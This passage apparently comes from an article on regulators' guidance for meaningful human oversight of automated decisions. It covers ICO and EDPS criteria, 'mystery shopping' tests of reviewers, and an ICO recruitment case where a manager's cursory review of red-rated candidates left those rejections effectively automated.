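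The reviewers who achieved a net gain of one could satisfy all of ICO's criteria and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. EDPS comes closer to asking for results, because it wants institutions to track measures such as the error detection rate and to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions. However, it describes its checklist as a self-assessment aid, not a test of legal compliance. It also says that a system shouldn't be in use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, as an optional way to check that their input is meaningful.

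*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on automated recruitment, shows why such tests are needed. Most employers said their tools only supported decisions that people made. One hiring manager had a dashboard that rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that these rejections were solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button.

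If an employer planted weak candidates among the greens, this manager might catch nearly all of them. The employer would have to plant strong candidates among the reds to discover the problem.
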